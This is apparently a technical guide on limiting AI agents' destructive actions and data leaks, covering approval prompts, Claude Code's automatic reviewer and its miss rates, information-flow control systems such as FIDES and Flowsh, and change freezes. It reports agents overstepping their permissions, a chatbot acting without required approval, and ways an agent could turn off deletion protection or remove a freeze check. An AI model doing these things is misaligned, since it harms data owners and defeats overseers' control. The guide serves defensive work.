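The defaults treat unmarked tools as unsafe, so harnesses could follow them. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect by pairing destructive tools with 25 applications. At present, 60.7% of the pairs have no enforced approval. If every application asked for approval before using any tool not marked as safe, that would fall to 5.4%. But for tools that the researchers' filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

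A harness could label the tools itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model classify 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. Under a rule that forbade one category of action, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the others. When the model classified ten deliberately difficult tools again, it gave five of them different action labels. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

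### Inspecting the planned change

Some tools can preview their changes before making them. Terraform, for example, can write its plan as JSON, which a policy engine can check before anyone applies the plan.

This method can reveal deletions that nobody asked for. Suppose Fernhill's agent receives a different task, which is to encrypt every volume. It changes one line in the Terraform file to `encrypted = true`. AWS cannot encrypt an existing volume in place, so Terraform plans to delete the volume and create an empty one. A shortened entry in the plan might look like this:

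```json
{
  "address": "aws_ebs_volume.photos",
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": {"encrypted": false, "tags": {"environment": "staging"}},
    "after": {"encrypted": true, "tags": {"environment": "staging"}}
  }
}
```

The deletion appears in the plan's list of actions, though not in the task or the edited line. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* recommends searching that list for "delete", which finds both plain deletions and replacements, whether Terraform deletes the old resource before or after creating the new one. The plan can also give the reason for a deletion. For example, if someone merely removes a resource's description from the file, Terraform will delete the resource, and the plan entry will list the reason as `delete_because_no_resource_config`.

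Searching a Terraform plan for "delete" misses some destructive changes. If an agent sets the retention period for a database's automatic backups to zero days, Terraform lists an "update", but AWS deletes the existing automatic backups. To catch this, a rule must compare the values before and after the change.

The plan covers only what Terraform manages, so a direct request to the provider bypasses the check. The harness must also apply the saved plan that the engine examined. If the agent runs `terraform apply` without that saved plan, Terraform calculates a new one, which may differ. Databases allow a rougher version of this check. A program can run a deletion inside a transaction, count the affected rows, and roll back the transaction if there are too many.

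The engine would identify the deletion of the photo volume but wouldn't apply Fernhill's rule, which covers volumes in production, because this volume is tagged as staging. Production attaches the volume through a nightly script, so the dependency doesn't appear in staging's Terraform plan. The stricter version of the rule, which covers every volume not known to be in staging, would also miss the deletion because of the tag. The command pattern does better only because it doesn't use the tag.

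Fernhill could replace the single tag with a list of users, `used_by: staging, production`, and ask about any volume that staging does not use alone. It could fill in the list from the provider's log of past attachments, which would show production's server attaching the volume every night.

### Protection on the resource itself

The first three methods check a request, while the fourth sets the limit on the volume or database itself, so it applies to every request that reaches the provider, whether an agent, a script or an engineer sent it. Providers offer this protection in three main forms.

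**Deletion protection** is a setting that makes the provider reject any request to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Amazon's managed databases offer it.

A **resource lock** is a separate rule that an administrator attaches to one resource or a group of them. Microsoft Azure has one kind that forbids deletion and a stricter kind that also forbids changes.

With **delayed deletion**, the system accepts the request but keeps the data for a set time, as Railway now does for 48 hours. People can discover a mistake during that time, so the system does not have to detect it in advance.

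A lock would have saved the photo volume regardless of its tag or the tool the agent chose. But someone would have had to set the lock, and an engineer who thought of the volume as a staging resource might not have bothered. Fernhill can avoid relying on engineers to know which volumes matter by locking every volume at creation, though staging clean-ups would then need an extra step to unlock them.

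If the provider refuses a deletion because protection is on, an agent trying to finish its task may be able to turn the protection off and try again. The protection is only useful against agents if their credentials don't let them change it. By default, Azure lets only a few powerful roles manage locks, which helps only as long as the agent doesn't have one of those roles.

The `prevent_destroy` setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource it is set on. But the setting is part of the resource's block in the configuration file, so an agent that deletes the whole block also removes the protection.

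Most of these protections apply to the resource but not to the data in it. A command can still empty the orders table in a database with deletion protection, and a server can still overwrite files on a locked volume.

### Whether anyone can undo it

The same command can do very different amounts of damage in different projects. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, which can be a day's work or nothing at all. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now receives the repository's current status before it evaluates a command of this kind.

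For a volume, the main outside fact is the backup. It has to exist, survive the deletion, unlike the copies inside PocketOS's volume, and be recent enough to be useful. The permanent loss is everything written since the last backup that survives:

data lost = data written between the last surviving backup and the deletion

The damage done by the same delete command can depend on where the backup is stored. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fernhill takes 40 orders an hour and backs up its order database at 02:00. If an agent deletes the database at 10:15 and the backup is in a separate account, the shop loses 8.25 hours of orders, or 330 in total. If the backup was on the same volume as the database, the shop loses its entire order history.

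When a request arrives, a policy engine can look up the age and location of the latest backup, but it can't easily check whether the backup works, which people usually learn by restoring it. Recovery also takes time. Fernhill might let an agent delete the photo volume without approval if a copy from the past day existed elsewhere, because the website would keep showing the smaller pictures during the restore. The order database should need approval even with a perfect backup, since customers could not buy anything while Joan restored it.

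Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which edits to files inside the project skip the automatic review because people can inspect them later through version control. This is reasonable for source code, but version control does not cover files that git has been told to ignore, such as a local database. A reversible edit to a Terraform file can also lead to an irreversible deletion when somebody applies it.

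### What happens when a person is asked

Fernhill's deletion rule ends in "ask", so it prevents a harmful deletion only if the person asked refuses it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

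A controlled test that Anthropic published with the newer figure is stronger evidence. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, saw a prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. Even so, the catch rate is so low that a much more careful engineer would still miss many dangerous commands. The test commands were also recognisable as dangerous from their text, whereas a request to delete a volume by its serial number looks the same whether the volume is empty or holds the photographs.

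People did better in Yan's experiment, which was also a simulation. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to approve every action, they blocked about 60% of those seven. They may have done better than people in Anthropic's test because there were only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, but the different tasks and participants may also explain the result.

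Yan also let 35 of the participants write rules in advance for four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant requested approval. They were then more lenient than the participants who approved every action individually. When the assistant proposed, without being asked, to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 of the 34 participants in that group agreed, as did 17 of the 29 who had written an "ask" rule for deletions. Even if the other six rule-writers had all refused, 49% of the rule-writers would have agreed, compared with 35% of the other group.

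The numbers for any one action are small, but the same pattern held for all seven. Yan does not establish why. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk. Similarly, a shop that writes "ask" throughout its specification may have recorded a preference for caution without deciding anything.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They found that the commercial products often force users to choose between frequent approval requests and automatic review by a language model that users can neither see nor control. The Claude chatbot did not always ask before using a permission set to "Needs approval". It created an email draft without asking and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt.

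None of the 21 research systems combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner did not run an experiment with users, so their study shows which choices users have but not how well they make them.

It is easier to improve the content of an approval request than the reviewer's attention. If the request contains only `aws ec2 delete-volume` and a volume ID, the reviewer can't judge whether the deletion is safe. The engine has already looked up the volume, so the request could include its name, size, last use, dependent systems and latest backup.

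Asking users to approve a plan before work starts may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans.

### Automatic review instead of a prompt

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a language model's review, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The reviewer evaluates an action by what it would do rather than by its wording, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the script's contents.

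The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
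| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to honest mistakes, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

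The reviewer in that version receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in a file cannot influence it. For the same reason, it could receive the command to apply a Terraform plan without the list of deletions.

In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they stopped. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

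Auto mode did much worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test on 128 operations scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many were file edits, which auto mode does not review. The photo volume resembles these scenarios more than it resembles Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands, because the danger depends on a fact about production that never comes up in the conversation. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

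### Harmless requests for each harmful one

How often a reviewer sees a real danger depends on what triggers a request. Suppose Fernhill's agents take 10,000 actions a month, ten of which would do harm. The figures in this table are invented.

| What triggers a request | Requests | Harmful ones among them | Harmless requests for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 3,000 | 10 | 299 |
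| Any deletion | 200 | 8 | 24 |
| Deletion of something production uses, without a separate backup from the past day | 15 | 6 | 1.5 |

The broadest rule covers every harmful action, but reviewers may stop very few of them. Anthropic's testers provide rough catch rates of 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts. At the 5% rate, reviewers would stop an average of 0.5 of the ten harmful changes. At the 17% rate, they would stop an average of 1.4 of the eight harmful deletions.

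Under the narrowest rule, the reviewer never sees four of the ten harmful actions. The rule still prevents more harm than the rule for all deletions if Joan catches more than about 23% of the other six (8 × 0.17 ÷ 6). That seems achievable because she knows the systems and would receive one request every two days. The advantage disappears if the engine's facts are wrong. With the original staging tag, for example, the photo volume would not be among the 15.

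At auto mode's published error rates, the same invented month would produce about 40 false alarms (0.4% of 9,990 harmless actions) and 8.3 correctly blocked harmful actions (17% are missed), a ratio of about five to one. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two rates on different sets of actions.

### More approvals or easier recovery

Specialists disagree about whether to rely more on approval requests or on making deletion recoverable. Under the protocol's specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and Yao and colleagues advise developers to turn on approval in their applications. Wang and colleagues give the fullest argument for approval requests, which is that some decisions depend on facts that only the user has and that no model can infer, however capable it is.

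Wang and colleagues concede that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want systems to prompt only where the risk justifies it. Their argument also depends on the person being asked knowing the relevant facts. Tom does not know that production uses the photo volume, but Joan might, which is a reason to name her in the rule.

The reviewers' poor record is a reason to make destructive operations recoverable. A 48-hour delay protects the data even if the tag is wrong, the agent uses an unexpected route and the reviewer approves without reading. It also interrupts nobody. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, which also limit damage without requiring anyone's approval.

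Recovery also has limits. Nobody can recall a sent message or a leaked file, and restoring a database does not bring back the customers who left while it was down. Keeping deleted data costs money, and a shop may have to erase a customer's details when the customer asks. An agent could also empty the recycle bin or delete the backups.

For volumes and databases, the evidence favours making deletion recoverable first, then requiring approval for the few actions that would remove the means of recovery. These include erasing data before the delay ends, turning off deletion protection, deleting backups and shortening how long the provider keeps them. Few ordinary tasks need any of these, so Joan would see few requests and have reason to read each one. Deleting the live order database would still need her approval because it would cause an outage.

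The delay must be long enough for somebody to notice the loss. If Tom's agent deletes the photo volume on Tuesday morning, production's script fails that night, and Joan has until Thursday morning to restore the volume. If production used the photos only for a quarterly catalogue, nobody would miss them within 48 hours. Fernhill would then need a delay of more than three months, or someone who knows about the catalogue to read the request.

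## Data classification

A delay before deletion gives Joan time to restore lost data, but it does not help with leaked data. To prevent leaks, software must identify which data are sensitive and where the agent is sending them. Fernhill's specification labels the customers table as personal, but no rule uses the label yet.

### Labels on resources, columns and documents

The simplest label is a tag on a whole cloud resource. AWS access policies can refer to these tags, so Fernhill could keep agents out of any database tagged `data: personal`. That would be too coarse for the shop's main database, because the tag would cover the list of garden tools as well as the customer records.

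Data warehouses can label single columns. In Google's BigQuery, an administrator attaches a policy tag to a column, and a query that reads the column fails unless the account has permission for that tag. In Snowflake, an administrator can attach a masking rule to a tag, and the warehouse then conceals the values in columns with that tag. A document's label needs to stay with it when somebody emails the file or moves it to another folder, and Microsoft's Purview does this by writing its sensitivity label into the file's metadata.

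A policy engine has to identify which objects a request would touch before it can look up their labels. A request to download a file names the file. But the query `SELECT * FROM customers` reads every column without naming any, and a query on a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) may read the customers table without naming it. The database resolves these references whenever it runs a query, so it can check column labels more reliably than the harness can.

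### A leak made of permitted steps

Suppose some of Fernhill's customers cannot complete their orders, and Tom Hale asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the error log and then the customers table, which Tom's account is allowed to read because he handles support cases. To reproduce the fault without touching live orders, the agent copies the table to staging, where everyone at the shop, including outside contractors, has read and write access. Each step is permitted, but the contractors can now read every customer's name and address.

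Information-flow control addresses this by tracking labels as data move. Its confidentiality rule is that sensitive data must not flow to a destination without authority to receive them. *SPA* (2026), which applies the method to agents that keep data between requests, traces this rule to the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s.

Fernhill first needs an order of labels, where ⊑ again means "no more sensitive than":

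public ⊑ internal ⊑ personal

Anything the agent produces takes the highest label among its inputs. If ℓ(x) is the label of x, and ⊔ (the "join") picks the higher of two labels, then:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

Each destination d has a ceiling c(d), the most sensitive label it may receive. A flow is permitted only if:

ℓ(data) ⊑ c(d)

Fernhill sets the ceiling for staging at internal. The error log is internal too, so Tom's task now ends differently.

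| Step | Check on each access | Label of what the agent has read | Check on the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | Allow | Internal | Allow |
| Read the customers table | Allow | Personal | Allow |
| Write the copy to staging | Allow | Personal | Deny |

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the cautious assumption is that all of them did. The refusal would therefore also apply to a bug report in which the agent typed one customer's address from memory. FORGE can express the same idea. In an example policy from Palumbo and colleagues, an action carries a secret if it depends on any earlier event that carried one.

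A single scale cannot express that support staff may read something but the sales team may not. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list the permitted readers. Only readers permitted for both sources may read data that combines them. If Joan, Tom and Amina may read the customers table, and Tom, Amina and a contractor may read the log, then only Tom and Amina may read a report that draws on both. The agent may send the report only where nobody else can read it.

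The timing of the check matters because an agent can copy a table with one command that both reads production and writes to staging. Before the command runs, the agent has read only the log, so a check on its current label would allow the copy. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) gives a similar example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Before the call runs, APPA's engine calculates the label the call would produce, and it checks again when the result comes back.

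### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

Most systems of this kind track two labels, one for how sensitive the data are and one for whether they come from a trusted source, since a web page or an email may contain planted instructions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, the planning model receives only the user's request and a description of the environment, and writes a Python program that fixes the possible sequences of tool calls. Data from tools can select a branch of the program but cannot add one. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An attacker could still influence a value inside a valid plan, so CaMeL also labels inputs by origin and checks the labels at each tool call, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Only the label checks would help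 Fernhill, because a planner given Tom's request might well include the copy to staging in its program.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner adapt as results arrive. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also read the variable, which raises the label of the whole conversation, or ask an isolated model a question about the contents. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy could allow the planner to see it. Fernhill's agent might ask whether the affected customers' addresses contain accented letters, and then test accented letters in staging without copying any addresses.

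FIDES controls direct copying but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent opens a public ticket only when a customer is in debt, even a blank ticket reveals the debt. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any tool that might write publicly once the agent had used one that might read secrets.

Several successors appeared in 2026:

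- **PRUDENTIA**, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies.
- **APPA** responds to a refusal with a list of permitted ways to continue, such as reading the data in a separate session.
- **Flowsh**, by Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, tracks labels through shell commands. Like Tether, it monitors what each command does and checks file changes and network requests before they take effect.

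The table compares each system with an unprotected agent. The FIDES completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| System and model | Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 50%, compared with 84% | 0, compared with 152 |
| PRUDENTIA, o4-mini | WASP, on a simulated GitLab site | 73%, compared with 65% | 0%, compared with 25% |
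| APPA, three models | Bench-Corp, 20 multi-step office tasks | 87–91%, compared with 90–93% | 0%, compared with 30–40% |
| Flowsh, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 office tasks without approvals | 59%, compared with 94% | 0 of 40, compared with 51 of 51 |

FIDES lost many tasks, but an ordinary agent under the same policies did worse, at 42%. PRUDENTIA's gain is easier to explain. An agent can do the WASP tasks, which involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, without reading untrusted text, and the planted instructions often distracted the unprotected agent. Kravchenko and colleagues also tried two FIDES setups on Bench-Corp. These completed 36–46% of tasks and let 26–35% of attacks succeed, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the setups themselves, and the policies left out some of the benchmark's rules, such as the exact permitted recipient.

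Flowsh was tested against the strongest attacker, who controlled the model's output completely once the model read planted text. When a simulated user could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 88% of the office tasks with 1.2 approval requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that had to ask about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 0.4 requests instead of 9.7, but completed 68% of runs instead of 78%. The simulated user never made a mistake, very unlike the testers in Anthropic's study.

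A perfect score on AgentDojo is now weak evidence that labels work. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out because recent models resist its planted instructions without any defence. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which enforces labels through a programming-language library, reports that its own system and CaMeL withstood all 105 attacks with their policies switched off. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The only attack recorded as successful against it was a case where the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, because the benchmark searched for that name and counted a match as a success for the attacker.

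### Planted instructions and ordinary mistakes

Tom's agent leaked the customers table without an attacker, and the policies in most of these tests would have allowed it. PRUDENTIA and Flowsh allow an agent to send data out if every recipient may read the data, or if only trusted information has influenced the agent. The second condition assumes that an agent influenced only by trusted information is doing what its user wants. If Fernhill treats its own log and database as trusted, the agent meets that condition and can copy the table to staging.

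Kim and colleagues point out that an administrator can make Flowsh apply the stricter rule by removing one entry from its configuration, though this would lead to more approval requests. They did not measure the increase. All 15 of their runs with trusted but confidential data succeeded without an approval request, but the policy did not require one in those runs. When confidential data were mixed with untrusted data, so that the check on recipients did apply, the agent completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and 6 of 27 without. An organization that applied the stricter rule to everything might see similar results.

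Agents often read personal data they don't need, even when nobody is trying to make them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks that contained no planted instructions and could all be finished without reading unnecessary personal data. In one group of tasks, an agent could request either the two fields it needed or the patient's whole record. Every agent read more than it needed in some tasks, from 6.8% of them for Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read unnecessary data more often, although GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks and read too much in only 20.6%. A database that withheld labelled columns would prevent some of this whichever model Fernhill used.

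Other tests measure what data agents pass on. *CI-Work* (2026) reports violation rates in simulated office work from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, though GPT-5.2 both wrote the tasks and scored them. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 routine jobs, including managing code repositories. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent handled all 12 both correctly and safely, and that agents often mishandled data while completing the task successfully. These studies establish the problem, but none measures how much of it information-flow control would prevent.

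### Missing, wrong and lost labels

All of these rules depend on correct labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their tests of FIDES therefore included no attacks through a field that someone forgot to label.

Fernhill has forgotten to label its orders table, which contains names and delivery addresses. If the policy engine treats unlabelled data as internal, the agent can copy the orders to staging and leak much the same information. If the engine treats unlabelled data as personal, the agent cannot copy the unlabelled list of garden tools either. Flowsh's example configuration takes the cautious option and lets only the user read an unlabelled file.

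APPA instead marks such data as unknown and lets the agent work with them until a check depends on the label. An approved program must then supply the label, or APPA refuses the call. A company can therefore start with a few labels and add more where refusals occur. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this approach is as safe as labelling everything in advance, but only if the program never assigns too low a label.

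That program will often be an automatic classifier, and published accuracy figures for classifiers can be misleading. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studied leaked US diplomatic cables, many of which still contained their classification markings. A model could score well by finding the marking instead of judging the content. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that removing these markings lowered the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier by nearly 13 percentage points. Unlabelled company data have no such markings, so the lower figure is more relevant.

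Even a correctly measured accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. About half of the 16,000 cables in that test were sensitive, but most columns in a shop's database are not. Suppose Fernhill has 620 columns, of which 20 hold personal data, and a classifier finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 600. It labels 588 columns correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but leaves two personal columns open and restricts 30 harmless ones. A program that flagged nothing would score 97%. Joan would do better to ask how many personal columns the classifier misses, and to review by hand the 48 it flags.

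Correct labels can also disappear when somebody copies the data. Amazon's managed databases copy tags to a snapshot only if that option is on. A column exported to a CSV file loses its tag because the format has no place for one. Flowsh stores labels in extended attributes, which are extra fields that the file system keeps with each file. The labels therefore survive a restart, and commands run by the agent cannot change them. But Git does not store extended attributes, so a file loses its label when it passes through a repository.

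Data can also lose its label when it is reworded, if the check covers only the outgoing text. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lists the records that may have influenced a message and gives those records to the checker, which can then look for paraphrases and coded references.

### Labels that only rise

Since output takes the highest label among its inputs, a session's label never falls. With Fernhill's three labels, it can rise at most twice, from public to internal to personal. Once it reaches personal, the agent cannot write anything to staging, not even a note that it has restarted the test server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end of this process "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

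Coarse tracking makes labels rise faster. Flowsh gives one label to each network address, so if Fernhill's database had a single address, an agent that looked up the price of a spade would get the label "personal". Flowsh also counts a whole file as read if a command merely opens it. Finer tracking would require analyzing each program the agent runs, which Kim and colleagues consider burdensome.

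A more practical remedy is to keep sensitive data out of the main session, as FIDES does with variables. In APPA, the agent can open a side session that reads the data and returns only a value in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. Removing this feature reduced task completion on Bench-Corp from 88% to 56.5% with one of the models. Still, even a choice from a list can reveal something about a customer, and somebody has to decide the answer's label beforehand.

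### Who may lower a label

Tom could reproduce the fault with a masked copy, in which a script replaces names and addresses with invented ones. The script reads the customers table, so under the join rule its output is still labelled personal, and staging rejects it. Somebody has to authorise a lower label, a step security researchers call declassification. If the agent could do this itself, the limit would be only advisory.

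Fernhill could write the exception into its specification:

```yaml
lowering:
  - script: mask-customers
    from: personal
    to: internal
    owner: joan.pereira
```

This works only if the agent cannot edit the script and Joan has checked that it masks every column that identifies a customer. APPA has a similar mechanism, with fixed labels for what a script may receive and produce. It also lets a person, a fixed rule or a second model approve one exact call. The approval does not change the label, so sending the same data again needs a new approval. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation. They prefer approval of individual calls.

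Masking could be a problem for Tom, because a script that replaces every address may also remove the fault if accented letters in the addresses cause it. Fernhill could instead set up a restricted test area that accepts data labelled up to "personal" and that only Joan and Tom can read. The agent could then copy the real table there without anyone lowering the table's label.

### Showing the label to the model

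A harness could also show the model the label, for instance by adding "personal data" to a query result. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether this reduces leaks, by running the same task with and without a sensitivity label.

PRUDENTIA comes closest. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES needed 36.8, and it completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. But the planner also had worked examples, a planning tool and the option of asking the user to vouch for untrusted data, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test the effect of displaying labels separately. The result suggests that a model can use labels to plan around refusals. It does not show whether a model would respect a label that nothing enforces, because a policy engine enforced the limits throughout.

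The evidence on unenforced rules is less encouraging, though it comes from older models. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) gave models a company's access rules and found that the models did not follow the rules consistently, even in simplified versions. PrivacyPeek includes files marked "CONFIDENTIAL: DO NOT READ", but they belong to different tasks from the unmarked files, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the warning. Defences in the prompt prevented only a small fraction of the unnecessary reading in that benchmark.

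Fernhill could run the missing test itself with invented customer records. It would give an agent Tom's task 100 times with the label in the query result and 100 times without it, leave staging open, and count how often the table ended up in staging.

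## Freeze periods

Fernhill's labels and deletion rule apply all year, while a freeze blocks otherwise routine changes only between its start and end times.

AWS suggests a freeze when a company expects heavy demand, such as during a marketing promotion, or when few administrators are available, such as over the holidays. The GitLab handbook page *Change Management* reserves the strictest freezes for times when few staff are available or the platform is unstable. GitLab's year-end freeze runs from 23:00 UTC on 20 December to 09:00 on 5 January.

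Finished work piles up during a freeze. GitLab's *2023-04-05* (2023), a plan for deploying during a freeze, states that GitLab.com receives 100 to 200 changes a day and normally deploys about five times a day, so a typical deployment contains 20 to 40 changes. If engineers kept working through a four-day freeze, the next deployment could contain 400 to 800 changes, and a fault would be much harder to trace. GitLab therefore planned a few deployments in the middle of the freeze.

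### The freeze as a condition

A policy engine can treat a freeze as a condition on time and scope. It denies a request made at time t if all four of these lines are true:

```
start ≤ t < end
the object is one of the frozen systems
the action is one of the frozen kinds of change
no valid exception covers the request
```

Freeze times need a time zone. Fernhill's freeze starts at 18:00 UTC, and an engineer in Amsterdam who read that as local time would stop work an hour early. A weekly freeze written in UTC also starts at a different local hour in summer than in winter.

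The kinds of change a freeze blocks are harder to define. GitLab has a "hard" freeze that blocks almost everything and a "soft" one that blocks risky infrastructure changes but permits most deployments. Even so, in GitLab's *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, an employee said the policy's wording and the dates in the deployment tool did not seem to agree about code deployments, and asked which to change. Atlassian's *Block visible changes for a period of time* lists the kinds of change that a customer's freeze will stop, and Atlassian rolls out everything else as usual.

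Fernhill's own rule is too broad because it denies any change to anything in production by anyone. Read literally, it would stop the shop's website from saving an order, since that changes the production database. The rule should cover engineers, agents and deployment scripts but exempt the website's account.

A freeze also needs an owner who can correct it. GitLab's *2025-12-22* (2025), the record of a hard freeze, names a responsible person. Its title gives the end date as 5 January 2026, but its end-date field contains 5 December 2026. A person would probably have noticed the error, but a program that relied on the field would have extended the freeze by eleven months.

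### What existing formats block

AWS Systems Manager, a set of tools for operating servers, includes a Change Calendar that stores freezes in iCalendar format. Google Calendar and Outlook export this format, so Joan Pereira could import the entry that Fernhill's engineers already see. A calendar is either open to changes except during events or closed to changes except during events. AWS's *Updating a change calendar* warns that switching between the two reverses the effect of every event, so an existing freeze would become a period when changes are allowed.

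The calendar can block four kinds of Systems Manager action: automated runbooks (scripted procedures), change requests, maintenance windows, and the repeated application of settings to servers. It does not block runbooks until an administrator turns on the connection, according to AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation* (2026). Any other program has to query the calendar before it makes a change. If Tom Hale's agent sends `aws ec2 delete-volume` straight to the provider, the calendar does not block the command.

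An access policy can block that command. AWS's *Allows access based on date and time* shows how to limit permissions to a period, and Fernhill could use the same condition to deny them:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["ec2:DeleteVolume", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateGreaterThanEquals": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-20T18:00:00Z"},
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-02T08:00:00Z"},
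    "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production"}
  }
}
```

AWS evaluates this policy on each call, whichever tool sends it. But Fernhill has to list every action it wants to freeze, and the photo volume would again be exempt because of its tag.

GitLab's *Freeze Periods API* defines a deploy freeze for one project by a start, an end and a time zone. It has no field for an owner, an exception or a type of change. The start and end are in cron format, a notation for recurring times that cannot specify a year, so a Christmas freeze would recur every December until somebody deleted it.

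During a freeze, GitLab sets a variable called `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE`, but GitLab's *Releases* explains that a deployment stops only if its job contains a line that checks the variable. An agent that can edit the job can remove that line. The check is also easy to get wrong. In feedback on GitLab's *Docs*, a user reported that the original example did not stop the deployment because GitLab created the variable only when the job ran, too late for the rule to read it.

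Argo CD, which updates applications on Kubernetes clusters to match a repository, calls each update a sync. Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes windows that allow or deny syncs. Each window has a schedule, a duration, a time zone and a list of applications, namespaces or clusters. A deny window overrides an allow window. An administrator can exempt manual syncs, which is useful in an emergency. The exemption is risky with agents, because a sync that an agent starts from an engineer's command line would presumably count as manual.

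Sometimes a company can freeze much less. GitLab's *Database upgrade DDL lock* describes a freeze that blocks only changes to the database's structure, because these could break the copying of data during a major upgrade. Engineers see a warning several days beforehand and can still deploy everything else.

| Format | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change Calendar | Four kinds of action in Systems Manager | Direct calls to the provider |
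| Access policy with dates | The listed calls to the provider | Unlisted calls and database commands |
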